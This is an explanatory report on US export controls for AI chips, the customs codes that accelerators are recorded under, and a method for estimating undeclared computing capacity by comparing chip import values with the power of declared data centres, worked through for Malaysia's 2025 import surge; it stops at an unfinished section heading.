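# Surges in AI chip trade as a sign of undeclared computing capacity, and the end-use checks that follow them up

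## Background: AI chips, export controls and what "undeclared" means

Customs records show how many AI chips enter a country, and licences, building permits and company reports show roughly how many its data centres can hold. When a country or company imports far more chips than its known data centres have room for, the excess may be in a warehouse, in an unannounced data centre, or in a country barred from receiving it. Journalists, researchers and export-control officials treat a large excess as a reason to ask where the chips went. Most of the public evidence concerns Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. It focuses on Nvidia's sales to Malaysia and Singapore, and on China, where US law has restricted sales of the most powerful chips since 2022.

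### From a wafer in Taiwan to a rack in a data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do the many calculations that AI requires in parallel. Training or running a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another. A chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units can therefore do this work much faster than a general-purpose processor with a few dozen powerful ones. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that Nvidia first sold for video games.

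Nvidia's data-centre GPUs come in generations: the A100, then the Hopper family (the H100 and H200), then Blackwell (the B200 and its relatives). They differ so much in speed that a chip count is a poor measure of computing capacity, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. *Diversion and resale* (2026) is an estimate of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It counts six A100s as 1.9 H100-equivalents, and a batch of about 80,000 newer chips, half of them B200s, as about 141,000.

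An accelerator needs an ordinary processor to feed it data, fast links to its neighbours, a power supply and heavy cooling, and the connections are too dense for a customer to wire by hand. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) accordingly lists rack-scale systems, subsystems and modules as the forms in which customers receive its data-centre products. A common server holds eight GPUs on one board, and the GB200 NVL72 is a whole rack with 72. Exporters therefore usually ship computers, and the price covers a good deal besides the chips. US controls apply to the chip and to any board or system that contains it, so putting an H100 in a server does not remove the licence requirement.

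Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes and packages most of them (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, 2026). Packaging here means mounting the processor next to stacks of fast memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the products. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build them into machines, and distributors and system integrators sell the machines to the companies, universities and governments that run data centres. The largest cloud providers often buy directly from Nvidia.

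Any of these handovers can cross a border. According to Tom's Hardware, a chip or finished unit may go through several rounds of testing and make more than one trip before it reaches a customer. Vietnam, for example, has chip-testing plants, which are a legitimate reason to send accelerators there. The same accelerator can therefore appear in the trade statistics of two or three countries without anyone doing anything improper.

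Chips can also be invoiced to a different country from the one they are shipped to. Customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the company's filing, the goods behind such sales almost always went elsewhere. US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed in Singapore. In *Segment Information* (2026), Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe. A large revenue figure for a country in Nvidia's accounts is therefore weak evidence that the chips are there, so the comparison with data-centre capacity has to start from customs records.

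### US controls on sales to China

The US State Department licenses exports of defence articles, such as weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications and include AI chips (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*).

The controls on AI chips began in August 2022, when the US government imposed licence requirements covering Nvidia's A100 and H100. General rules followed on 7 October. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was adding advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the Commerce Control List of dual-use goods that may need a licence. The chip controls took effect on 21 October.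 BIS argued that China used such chips to develop weapons and speed up military planning. The rules identified restricted chips partly by their arithmetic performance and partly by their interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links.

A year later BIS closed that gap. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), released on 17 October 2023, describes rules that no longer considered interconnect speed. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new limit on performance density, roughly its performance per unit of chip area, and the A800 and H800 now fell under the controls. Sellers also needed a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company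 was in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer wanted delivery. BIS extended the licence requirement to more destinations because of reports of diversion through third countries, in which goods go to a destination or user other than the one declared. Nvidia names Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among the places affected.

Malaysia and Singapore were not on that list until a rule of November 2026 brought them in, which Morrison Foerster summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before then, an exporter could send accelerators to either country without a licence if the buyer was not Chinese-owned and the exporter knew of no forbidden use. An earlier, broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have sorted all countries into three tiers with different licence terms. BIS announced on 13 May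 2025 that it would rescind that rule, two days before companies had to comply in full, as Miller & Chevalier recount in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Meanwhile, Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit under the 2023 limits. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, from its introduction in 2024 to April 2025. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). The new rule covered memory bandwidth as well as links between chips, and applied to any other chip that matched the H20 on those measures. The US government relented within months and issued some licences in August, but H20 sales under them came to only about $60 million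 because Beijing was by then discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. The ban also encouraged smuggling. Epoch AI cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found over $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China between April and July 2025.

President Trump then announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). A rule of 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial, under which officials normally refused applications, with case-by-case review. It applies to chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, including the H200. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United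 States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Because of the testing requirement, these chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, before going to China.

Nvidia (2026) reported that by late July it had shipped China only a fraction of the chips its licences allowed, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, because Beijing was restricting imports. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, but on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The article, a Reuters story, also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval.

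That last figure is hard to reconcile with the sales. Licensed shipments over the two quarters came to at most about $3.3 billion. If they accounted for the whole stock, each chip would have sold for some $5,500, whereas the H100s in Epoch AI's smuggling cases work out at around $25,000 each. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as licensed sales. If the stock is anywhere near that size, it is also an example of an innocent surge, with a huge number of accelerators held in one small territory and not installed in any data centre, hidden or otherwise.

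### What counts as declared

No treaty requires a country to declare how much AI computing capacity it has. Most states report their stocks of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency under safeguards agreements, and its inspectors check the reports, but nobody keeps similar records for AI chips. "Declared capacity" therefore means the total an analyst can assemble from documents that companies and officials wrote for other purposes, chiefly licences, end-user statements, planning approvals and company reports.

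Export licences are the most detailed of these. An applicant under the January 2026 rule must give the chip's specifications, describe the customer's physical security and its procedures for vetting its own clients, and list remote users with ties to any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. But a licence file exists only where the law requires a licence, which it did not for most sales to Malaysia and Singapore before November 2026. Most sales to the countries where the question comes up most therefore have no licence file.

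An end-user statement is a buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods and where. Its value depends on the signer's honesty, and Miller & Chevalier mention falsified statements and front companies among the evasion methods in recent BIS enforcement actions. Planning approvals come from local authorities, who are concerned with land, buildings and electricity. An approval can show that a site will draw 50 megawatts, but an analyst has to work out how many accelerators that would run. Companies report what they must disclose or want to advertise. A cloud provider courting investors may announce capacity it has not yet built, while a private firm may publish nothing at all.

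Undeclared compute includes accelerators that exist but are missing from the declared total, often only because no one reported them. For example, an operator that fills a hall in Malaysia with lawfully bought servers and tells no one has created undeclared compute, but may have broken no rule. The term also covers accelerators whose real location or user differs from the one declared, which is closer to what worries export-control officials.

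### Where the undeclared chips can be

The best-documented possibility is that the chips have moved on to a barred country. US prosecutors accuse several people at Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that sent them on to China. They draw on the comparison described above, alleging that the pass-through company had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, and the charges remain allegations. Epoch AI estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, which Epoch AI assumed to be between 10% and 80%.

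Sometimes the onward shipment also appears in trade data. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. This is transshipment, the routing of goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. The 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million, far less than the billions in the Supermicro case. Most smugglers presumably do not file accurate export declarations. The sign of their shipments is a build-up of imports in the transit country that no declared data centre accounts for.

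A second possibility, which would leave the same sign, is that the chips are still in the importing country at an undisclosed site. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, has come under scrutiny from US and Singaporean authorities, partly because the hardware it imported exceeds its declared data-centre capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg. That gap is equally consistent with resale to China, an unannounced data hall in Malaysia, or servers still in their crates. Nvidia has said in the past that it found no evidence of diversion. An import surge can raise suspicion in all these cases, but telling them apart takes further evidence, such as a matching export record or a site visit.

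Trade records don't help when the chips sit at a known site and the undisclosed part is the customer. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in a Malaysian data centre and use them over a network, without the chips crossing another border. The imports match the declared capacity, and an inspector would find all the chips at the declared site. Epoch AI leaves this kind of remote use out of its smuggling estimate because US rules generally permitted it in April 2026, subject to restrictions on particular uses and users. Finding it requires the data centre's customer list, which customs officers never see.

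## How customs statistics record AI chips, and how to turn dollars into a chip count

An importer or exporter files a customs declaration that describes the goods, states their value and quantity, names the other country and gives a product code from a fixed list. Statistical offices add up the declarations by code and country and publish monthly totals. No country publishes a separate total for AI accelerators, so anyone estimating how many went to Malaysia, for example, has to choose the codes most likely to contain them, add up the dollars and divide by an estimated price.

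### The codes an accelerator passes through

Customs statistics classify goods using the Harmonized System (HS), a list of codes that nearly all trading countries share. The codes get more specific from left to right. Chapter 84 covers machinery, heading 8471 covers computers, and subheading 8471.50 covers their processing units. The first six digits mean the same thing in every country that uses the system. Countries add their own digits after those, and the United States uses ten in total.

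An accelerator's customs code changes as manufacturers build it into larger products. A bare chip falls under 8542.31, together with the processors for phones, cars and laptops. The United States has a ten-digit code within that group specifically for GPUs. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), de Soyres, Haag and two other Federal Reserve economists found that US imports under this code were far lower than they would expect from TSMC's output of Nvidia chips. They think this is probably because most GPUs cross the border already mounted on cards or inside servers.

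Once a manufacturer has mounted the chip on a card, the usual code is 8473.30, for parts and accessories of computers. This was in dispute until January 2026, when Judge Wang of the US Court of International Trade ruled in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (Wang, 2026). The case concerned Nvidia boards that a cryptocurrency miner had imported from China in 2021. They carried a GA100 processor, the design behind the A100, with its graphics functions disabled. US customs had accepted 8473.30 at the border, but the government argued in court for 8543.90, a leftover category for parts of electrical machines. Wang asked whether each board was a part or accessory, whether it belonged to a computer, and whether people used it solely or mainly with computers. The boards did nothing until plugged into a machine with an ordinary processor, so Wang found that they met all three tests and fell under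 8473.30.

Nvidia's HGX baseboards, which hold several GPUs and the links between them, fall under code 8471.80, for "other units" of computers. The same code covers much simpler equipment. HMRC's *Information for ruling 600005312* (2023), a decision by the UK tax authority, applied it to a card that sends video from a computer to a television. Complete servers generally fall under 8471.50. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) applied that code to Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, and to each of the 18 trays inside it.

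Customs officials can class a device as a part even when it looks like a complete server. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) concerned an AI accelerator in its own rack-mountable chassis, with power supplies, fans and a main circuit board. The device works by connecting to a host server, and officials classed it as a part.

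| HS code | Form of the accelerator | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Bare chip | Processors for phones, cars and laptops |
| 8473.30 | Graphics card or add-in board | Gaming cards, memory modules, motherboards |
| 8471.80 | Baseboard with several GPUs | Video-output cards and other add-on units |
| 8471.50 | Server, server tray or full rack | Ordinary servers with no accelerators |

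Countries also apply the codes differently. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026), the United States recorded $12.9 billion of imports from Taiwan in July 2025 under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 combined, and Taiwan recorded nearly the same amount of exports to the United States, $13.3 billion. But the United States put $8.9 billion under 8471.50, where Taiwan put only $3.9 billion. A year earlier, in July 2024, Taiwan put $4.4 billion under 8471.80, and the United States put almost exactly that amount under 8473.30. An analyst who compared the two countries' records for only one of these codes would have seen billions of dollars of goods apparently missing.

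For this reason de Soyres and colleagues add the three codes together, leaving out laptops (8471.30) and bare chips. World trade in this basket was more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year before. They acknowledge that the basket includes gaming cards and ordinary servers and misses accelerators that traders file under other codes.

Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes by their relevance to AI infrastructure, and classed 23% of US imports in 2025 as AI-related. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* reports that the exercise covered more than 18,000 products, including cooling and power equipment. This broad basket suits the study of trade deficits, but a chip count needs the narrow one, because the import value of cooling equipment can't be converted into a number of GPUs.

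### What a monthly total leaves out

Customs forms record a quantity as well as a value, but the quantity is the number of items, and an item can hold any number of accelerators. In the GB300 ruling, 18 trays with four GPUs each enter Mexico and one finished rack leaves for the United States. The trade records would show 18 units entering Mexico and one leaving, for the same 72 GPUs. Analysts therefore mostly work with dollar values.

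Dollar values have the opposite weakness, because they rise with prices. The Hong Kong government (2026) reported that the unit value of imports from Taiwan, across all goods and not only electronics, rose 9.1% in the first five months of the year while their volume fell 3.8%. Someone looking only at value would have seen growth of about 5% and assumed that more goods were arriving.

Some imports are re-exported, meaning they are sold abroad without being substantially changed. In trading hubs, re-exports can make up almost all exports. *Hong Kong's Merchandise Trade with ASEAN and Individual Member States in 2025*, from Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department, lists HK$70.8 billion of re-exports to Malaysia against HK$1.1 billion of Hong Kong's own products. The corresponding figures are HK$83.7 billion and HK$2.6 billion for Thailand, and HK$22.5 billion and HK$1.1 billion for Indonesia.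 Re-exports also made up a quarter of Malaysia's own exports in December 2025, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *External Trade Statistics* (2026). They had grown 35% in a year, while exports of Malaysian products had grown 4%.

Subtracting re-exports from imports can overstate how many chips stayed in a country that assembles servers. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that the server maker Wiwynn has been assembling racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023, and that Supermicro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. GPU boards can enter Malaysia under 8473.30 or 8471.80 and leave inside servers under 8471.50. Because the servers count as Malaysian products rather than re-exports, the subtraction includes boards that have already left the country.

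Free trade zones count as outside a country's customs territory for the purpose of charging duty. Some statistics count goods when they reach a zone, and others only when the owner clears them for domestic use. The cryptocurrency miner in Wang's case took these steps separately, first moving its boards into a zone and then declaring them for use in the United States. Import figures generally leave out goods that only change planes at a country's airport, but the exporting country may still have recorded that country as the destination if the exporter named no other.

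Trade figures track where goods are shipped, whereas Nvidia's accounts, as the Singapore sales showed, assign sales by the customer's billing address. Comparing the two can mislead. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relays a calculation by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, which divided $5.33 billion of Malaysian imports from February to April 2025 by Nvidia's forecast quarterly revenue of $43 billion and got 13%. The correct result is closer to 12%. More importantly, the percentage is not Malaysia's share of Nvidia's sales, because the customs value of a server includes memory, casing and the assembler's margin, much of which Nvidia never receives.

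The figures also arrive late. Newspapers had reported Taiwan's October 2026 exports by 10 November. Malaysia's statistics office publishes around the 20th of the following month and marks its latest figures as preliminary. International databases that standardize figures across many countries take much longer. The Federal Reserve study came out in February 2026 with data that ended in July 2025. A courier can take a server from Malaysia to Hong Kong in a day or two, so goods may have been shipped elsewhere before even the earliest official figures appear.

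For some countries, data companies sell access to individual customs declarations or shipping documents. A single record can list the seller, buyer, model and price, so an investigator can follow a particular server, which isn't possible with national totals. C4ADS used Southeast Asian trade data to find the 50 diverted shipments described earlier. The shipments averaged about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-GPU server.

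However, a count based on shipment records includes only chips that the documents mention, and a smuggler can write "computer parts" on the form. Many governments also never release individual declarations, so coverage is patchy. National totals include every declared shipment with a plausible code, even if it is badly described. It is easier to spot a surge in the totals and then look for the companies behind it in the shipment records.

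### The Malaysian surge of early 2025

The best-known example is Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under customs codes that include GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives $1.12 billion for January 2025, $627 million for February, $1.96 billion for March and $2.74 billion for April, a total of $6.45 billion. TrendForce gives $4.88 billion for the whole of 2024. The press took the monthly figures from a post on X by a user who had gone through the Taiwanese data, and headlines called them Malaysia's GPU imports.

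The press has reported three different values for March. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, published a few weeks earlier, put it at $1.87 billion, and TrendForce also gives $2.40 billion. All three trace to Taiwan's trade administration.

The $1.87 billion is the easiest figure to match to a customs code, and it probably covers only subheading 8471.80. Tom's Hardware describes it as "computer systems", meaning all of heading 8471, including cheap laptops, but the post it quotes refers to "HS84718", which is subheading 8471.80. The same series was only $3.4 million in March 2023, which is very little for all the computers, storage drives and laptops that Taiwan sold to Malaysia in a month. The narrower code also fits how Taiwan records its exports to the United States, with more than three times as much under 8471.80 as under 8471.50 in March 2025.

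The $1.96 billion appears to be the same measure with a few more codes added. Computer parts under heading 8473 came to $61 million that month, which brings the total to $1.93 billion and leaves about $25 million, perhaps from 8471.50. The March 2023 figures leave a remainder of about the same size. The article lists no codes, so this reconstruction rests on how closely the sums match.

A broader category of goods can't explain why the $2.40 billion figure is higher than the $1.87 billion one. TrendForce compares the $2.40 billion with $161 million in March 2024, when the $1.87 billion series stood at $402 million. If the $2.40 billion series included everything in the other, it would be larger in both years. Either the two cover different goods, Taiwan revised its data heavily, or somebody copied a number wrongly.

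Growth over the year to March was 366% in one version of the figures and 1,390% in another. Combining March from one report with April from the next can give a monthly rise of between 14% and 46%, while the consistent series gives 40%. A usable figure needs its list of codes, the country that recorded it, and the date it was downloaded.

Malaysia's total imports also rose, by 14.1% between March and April 2025, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin* (2025). That is roughly 16 billion ringgit, or $3.6 billion. The Taiwanese series rose by $0.8 billion over the same month, so accelerators could account for at most about a fifth of the increase. Total imports are too broad a measure to confirm a surge in one product, even one this expensive.

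### Where the figures stood in 2026

By 2026 the fastest growth had moved to Singapore, at least in Taiwan's export figures for all goods. The Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center put Taiwan's exports in October 2025 at $3.88 billion to Singapore and $3.51 billion to Malaysia. Its May 2026 figures were $9.50 billion for Singapore and $3.46 billion for Malaysia. Singapore's growth was uneven, with exports of $3.67 billion in the Center's February figures and $8.08 billion in its March figures.

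These totals include ordinary chips, machinery and everything else Taiwan sells, so they give only an upper limit on accelerator exports. Taiwan's total exports to Malaysia were $3.83 billion in the Center's April figures, so accelerators would have had to make up more than 70% of the total to match their April 2025 level. That is unlikely, because Taiwan also supplies Malaysia's large chip-packaging industry.

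The rise continued into the autumn for Southeast Asia as a whole, including Thailand and Indonesia. Taiwanese exports to the region reached a record $18.9 billion in September 2026, up 93.4% on the year (The Standard, *Taiwan says exports hit record in September on AI demand*), and $18.46 billion in October, up 83.8% (何, 2026, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*). Over the first ten months of the year, the region took more than a fifth of Taiwan's exports for the first time (聯合新聞網, *財部：前10月對美出口占比31.7% 寫近36年同期新高*).

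The growth rates need some discounting. The economist Meekita Gupta, quoted in The Standard, pointed out that Taiwan's server shipments had fallen sharply in September 2025, which made growth in September 2026 look stronger than it was. Malaysia's October figures, in 報新聞's *馬來西亞10月出口年增61.1%，貿易順差倍增至418億令吉* (2026), show total imports up 54.4% on the year and exports up 61.1%. Much of the boom evidently consisted of goods passing through the country's factories and ports.

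### From dollars to chips

The conversion itself is a single division:

*number of accelerators = customs value × share of that value in AI servers ÷ price per accelerator*

The price per chip must be the price of a complete server divided by the number of accelerators in it, because the customs value covers the whole machine. Using the list price of a bare GPU would overstate the number of chips.

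According to Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, or about $34,000 per GPU. At that price, April's $2.74 billion would have bought about 81,000 accelerators if all of it was spent on AI servers.

Chips in other transactions cost more than the $25,000 per H100 mentioned above. The Epoch AI list of smuggling cases puts the Supermicro servers at about $31,000 per chip. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in Chinese universities' purchases cost about $30,000 each. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order for 300 servers with eight H100s each, which is $50,000 per chip.

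| Price per accelerator | Accelerators in April 2025 ($2.74 billion) | Accelerators in January–April 2025 ($6.45 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 110,000 | 258,000 |
| $31,000 | 88,000 | 208,000 |
| $34,000 | 81,000 | 190,000 |
| $50,000 | 55,000 | 129,000 |

The highest count is twice the lowest. The $50,000 row probably undercounts because it uses the price a buyer in China paid a broker, while an exporter in Taiwan declares the price before any smuggler's markup. Epoch AI lists another case in which servers worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price resold for $230 million. For ordinary declared exports of that period, $25,000 to $37,500 per accelerator seems more reasonable, which gives 73,000 to 110,000 accelerators for April.

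The share of the value that comes from AI servers is harder to determine. Judging by the reported growth of the series, the goods counted in the $1.96 billion were worth only about $56 million in March 2023, before the boom. If trade in ordinary computer equipment had stayed at that level, it would make up about 3% of the 2025 figure and hardly affect the count. But server plants have opened in Johor since then, and they also buy boards for machines without accelerators. If ordinary hardware had grown to a fifth of the total, the April estimate at $34,000 per chip would drop from 81,000 chips to about 64,000.

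The same dollar value can also represent fewer chips but more computing capacity, depending on which models were shipped. If April's $2.74 billion of shipments were all H100s at $25,000 each, they contained about 110,000 chips, or 110,000 H100-equivalents. If they had the same mix as the Supermicro servers, about half of them the newer B200s, at an average of $31,000 each, they contained about 88,000 chips. Epoch AI's conversion puts the capacity of those chips at about 155,000 H100-equivalents, so the second mix has a fifth fewer chips but 40% more computing capacity. The customs record does not distinguish between the two mixes.

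## Comparing imports with what declared data centres can hold

The estimated 81,000 accelerators that reached Malaysia in April 2025 are a cause for concern only if the country had nowhere to run them. To find out, an analyst adds up the chips that ought to be in the country and subtracts the number that its known data centres could run:

*unexplained chips = opening stock + imports − recorded re-exports − retirements − chips that declared sites can power*

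All the terms count physical chips over the same period, such as a calendar year. H100-equivalents would not work here because electricity use does not rise in proportion to computing capacity. By Epoch AI's conversion, a B200 has more than twice the computing capacity of an H100, but it needs only about 30% more power.

### Where each number comes from

The opening stock is the number of accelerators already in the country when the period starts. Malaysia publishes no such figure, and the nearest substitute is earlier imports. TrendForce's $4.88 billion for 2024 would have bought about 144,000 chips at $34,000 each, if all the money went on AI servers and none of the servers left the country again. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Ownership doesn't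 establish location, though, because an American cloud company may keep its chips in Johor or in Texas.

The number of imported chips is estimated from customs values and an assumed price per chip. Re-export figures also come from customs, and they leave out anything a smuggler has misdescribed. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* describes 30 servers that customs officers found on 15 October 2026 in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipper had declared them as ordinary electronic goods. Had the officers missed them, the statistics would have shown no re-export of accelerators, and the chips would have remained unexplained in the comparison, as intended. The method fails if such goods pass straight through the free trade zone, because Malaysia may never have counted them as imports.

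Retirements are chips that their owners have scrapped. Nobody publishes a figure for them, but the number can't be large yet. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia took off only in December 2023, according to Tom's Hardware, so hardly any of Malaysia's accelerators are old enough to scrap. An analyst can set this term to zero for now.

The last term is the number of accelerators that declared data centres could run if they were full. If there are more chips than this, either the surplus is somewhere else or one of the inputs is wrong. If there are fewer, the sites have room for all of them, but that does not prove the chips are there. An operator could ship half its servers to China and leave their space empty, and the comparison would still show no unexplained chips.

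### How a site's power limits its chips

Operators describe the size of data centres in megawatts, because a hall full of AI servers usually runs out of electricity and cooling before it runs out of floor space. Converting megawatts to chips starts with the power a complete server draws. Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for its DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, which is about 1.3 kW per chip. That figure includes the server's two ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. The newer rack-scale systems need more power per chip. Nvidia's *Hardware* guide to the DGX GB200 gives about 120 kW for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, or 1.67 kW each. Supermicro's datasheet *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* gives 125 to 135 kW for its version, or up to 1.9 kW per chip.

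Power supply ratings are no substitute for these figures. The DGX H100 has six 3.3 kW supplies, which add up to nearly twice what the server can draw, because two are spares. Building wiring also has spare capacity. Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* describes a common arrangement in which a circuit with a capacity of 32.7 kW never carries more than 20.4 kW, so that the other circuits feeding the rack can take over if one fails. Estimating the number of chips in a hall from its electrical capacity can therefore give a figure that is much too high.

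All of this is IT load, the power that the computing equipment itself uses. The site also has to run its cooling and cover losses in its transformers and batteries. Engineers divide a site's total power by its IT load and call the ratio power usage effectiveness. A ratio of 1.3 is a reasonable assumption for Malaysia's climate, though individual sites will differ. It raises the requirement to about 1.69 kW for an H100 in an eight-chip server and about 2.17 kW for a Blackwell chip in a rack. The conversion is then:

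*chips a site can power = site power × share of that power for AI servers ÷ (power per chip × overhead ratio)*

A site with 50 megawatts (MW), all of it for AI, could run about 29,600 H100s or 23,000 Blackwell chips.

### The Malaysian surge in megawatts

At 1.3 kW each, April's 81,000 chips needed about 105 MW of IT load, or 137 MW with cooling. The roughly 190,000 that arrived from January to April needed 247 MW, or 321 MW with cooling. If they had all been Blackwell chips in racks, they would have needed 317 MW, or 412 MW with cooling. The assumed price per chip affects the estimate about as much. The four-month imports would need 335 MW of IT load at $25,000 per chip and 168 MW at $50,000.

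Published figures for Malaysia's data centre capacity differ by a factor of more than 30, depending on what they measure. According to a government report summarised in CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* (2026), data centres used 405 megawatts (MW) of electricity in 2024 and 710 MW in 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* gives a capacity of 1,400 MW in November 2026. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* cites industry estimates of around 5,700 MW for projects planned or under way in the state of Johor alone. The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar* reports that the 117 data centres Malaysia has approved would need up to 23,500 MW on completion.

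The approvals are no use for this comparison because even a very large import surge would fit within them. At 1.69 kW per chip, the approved 23,500 MW would run almost 14 million H100s, more than two-thirds of all the frontier AI chips Epoch AI counts in the world. It is also more power than the government expects data centres to need in 2040.

The figures for operating sites give a more useful range. The table starts from 334,000 chips at the end of April 2025, which is 144,000 from 2024 plus 190,000 from the first four months of 2025. It assumes no re-exports or retirements, since no separate figures exist for either.

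| Power of declared sites | Share running accelerators | Unexplained, if all H100s | Unexplained, if all Blackwell racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 MW (use in 2024) | All | 94,000 | 147,000 |
| 405 MW | Half | 214,000 | 241,000 |
| 710 MW (use in 2025) | All | None | 7,000 |
| 710 MW | Half | 124,000 | 170,000 |
| 1,400 MW (capacity, late 2026) | All | None | None |
| 1,400 MW | Half | None | 11,000 |

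The estimate of unexplained chips ranges from none to nearly three-quarters of the stock, mostly because of two unknowns. The first is the share of power that goes to accelerators. Malaysian data centres also run ordinary cloud services, and the one-half share in the table is only a guess. The second is how much capacity the sites had in the spring of 2025. They must have had more than they were using, but the 1.4 GW figure dates from a year and a half later, after a lot of building.

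Comparing imports with the growth in data centres' electricity use avoids having to estimate how many chips were already installed. That use rose by 305 MW between 2024 and 2025, enough for about 180,000 H100s with cooling. Four months of imports would have taken up all of that, leaving nothing for the other eight months' imports or for new machines without accelerators. This could be a sign of undeclared capacity, but timing may also explain some of the gap. A server that lands in April may wait months for a finished hall, and if the government's figures are annual averages, a chip that starts work in July adds only half its power draw to that year's figure.

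The 2026 figures suggest that data centres' electricity use did catch up with chip imports. The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports that data centres took an average of 7% of the country's power in 2026. CNA's article forecasts that the peninsula will consume 141.87 terawatt hours that year, an average of about 16.2 GW, and 7% of that is 1.1 GW. This estimate is rough because the two sources may not cover the same territory. Still, it implies that data centres have added some 700 MW since 2024, enough for more than 400,000 H100s. The chips imported in early 2025 could therefore all be running in Malaysia, but tens of thousands of them could also have left without a visible effect on power use, especially as imports continued after April.

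This method cannot detect small diversions. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed at the end of November 2026 that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre had gone to a Malaysian customer as a sample unit in late 2025. A rack like that draws about 120 kW, less than 0.02% of the power Malaysian data centres used that year. Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers.

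### Malaysia's plan to make operators disclose

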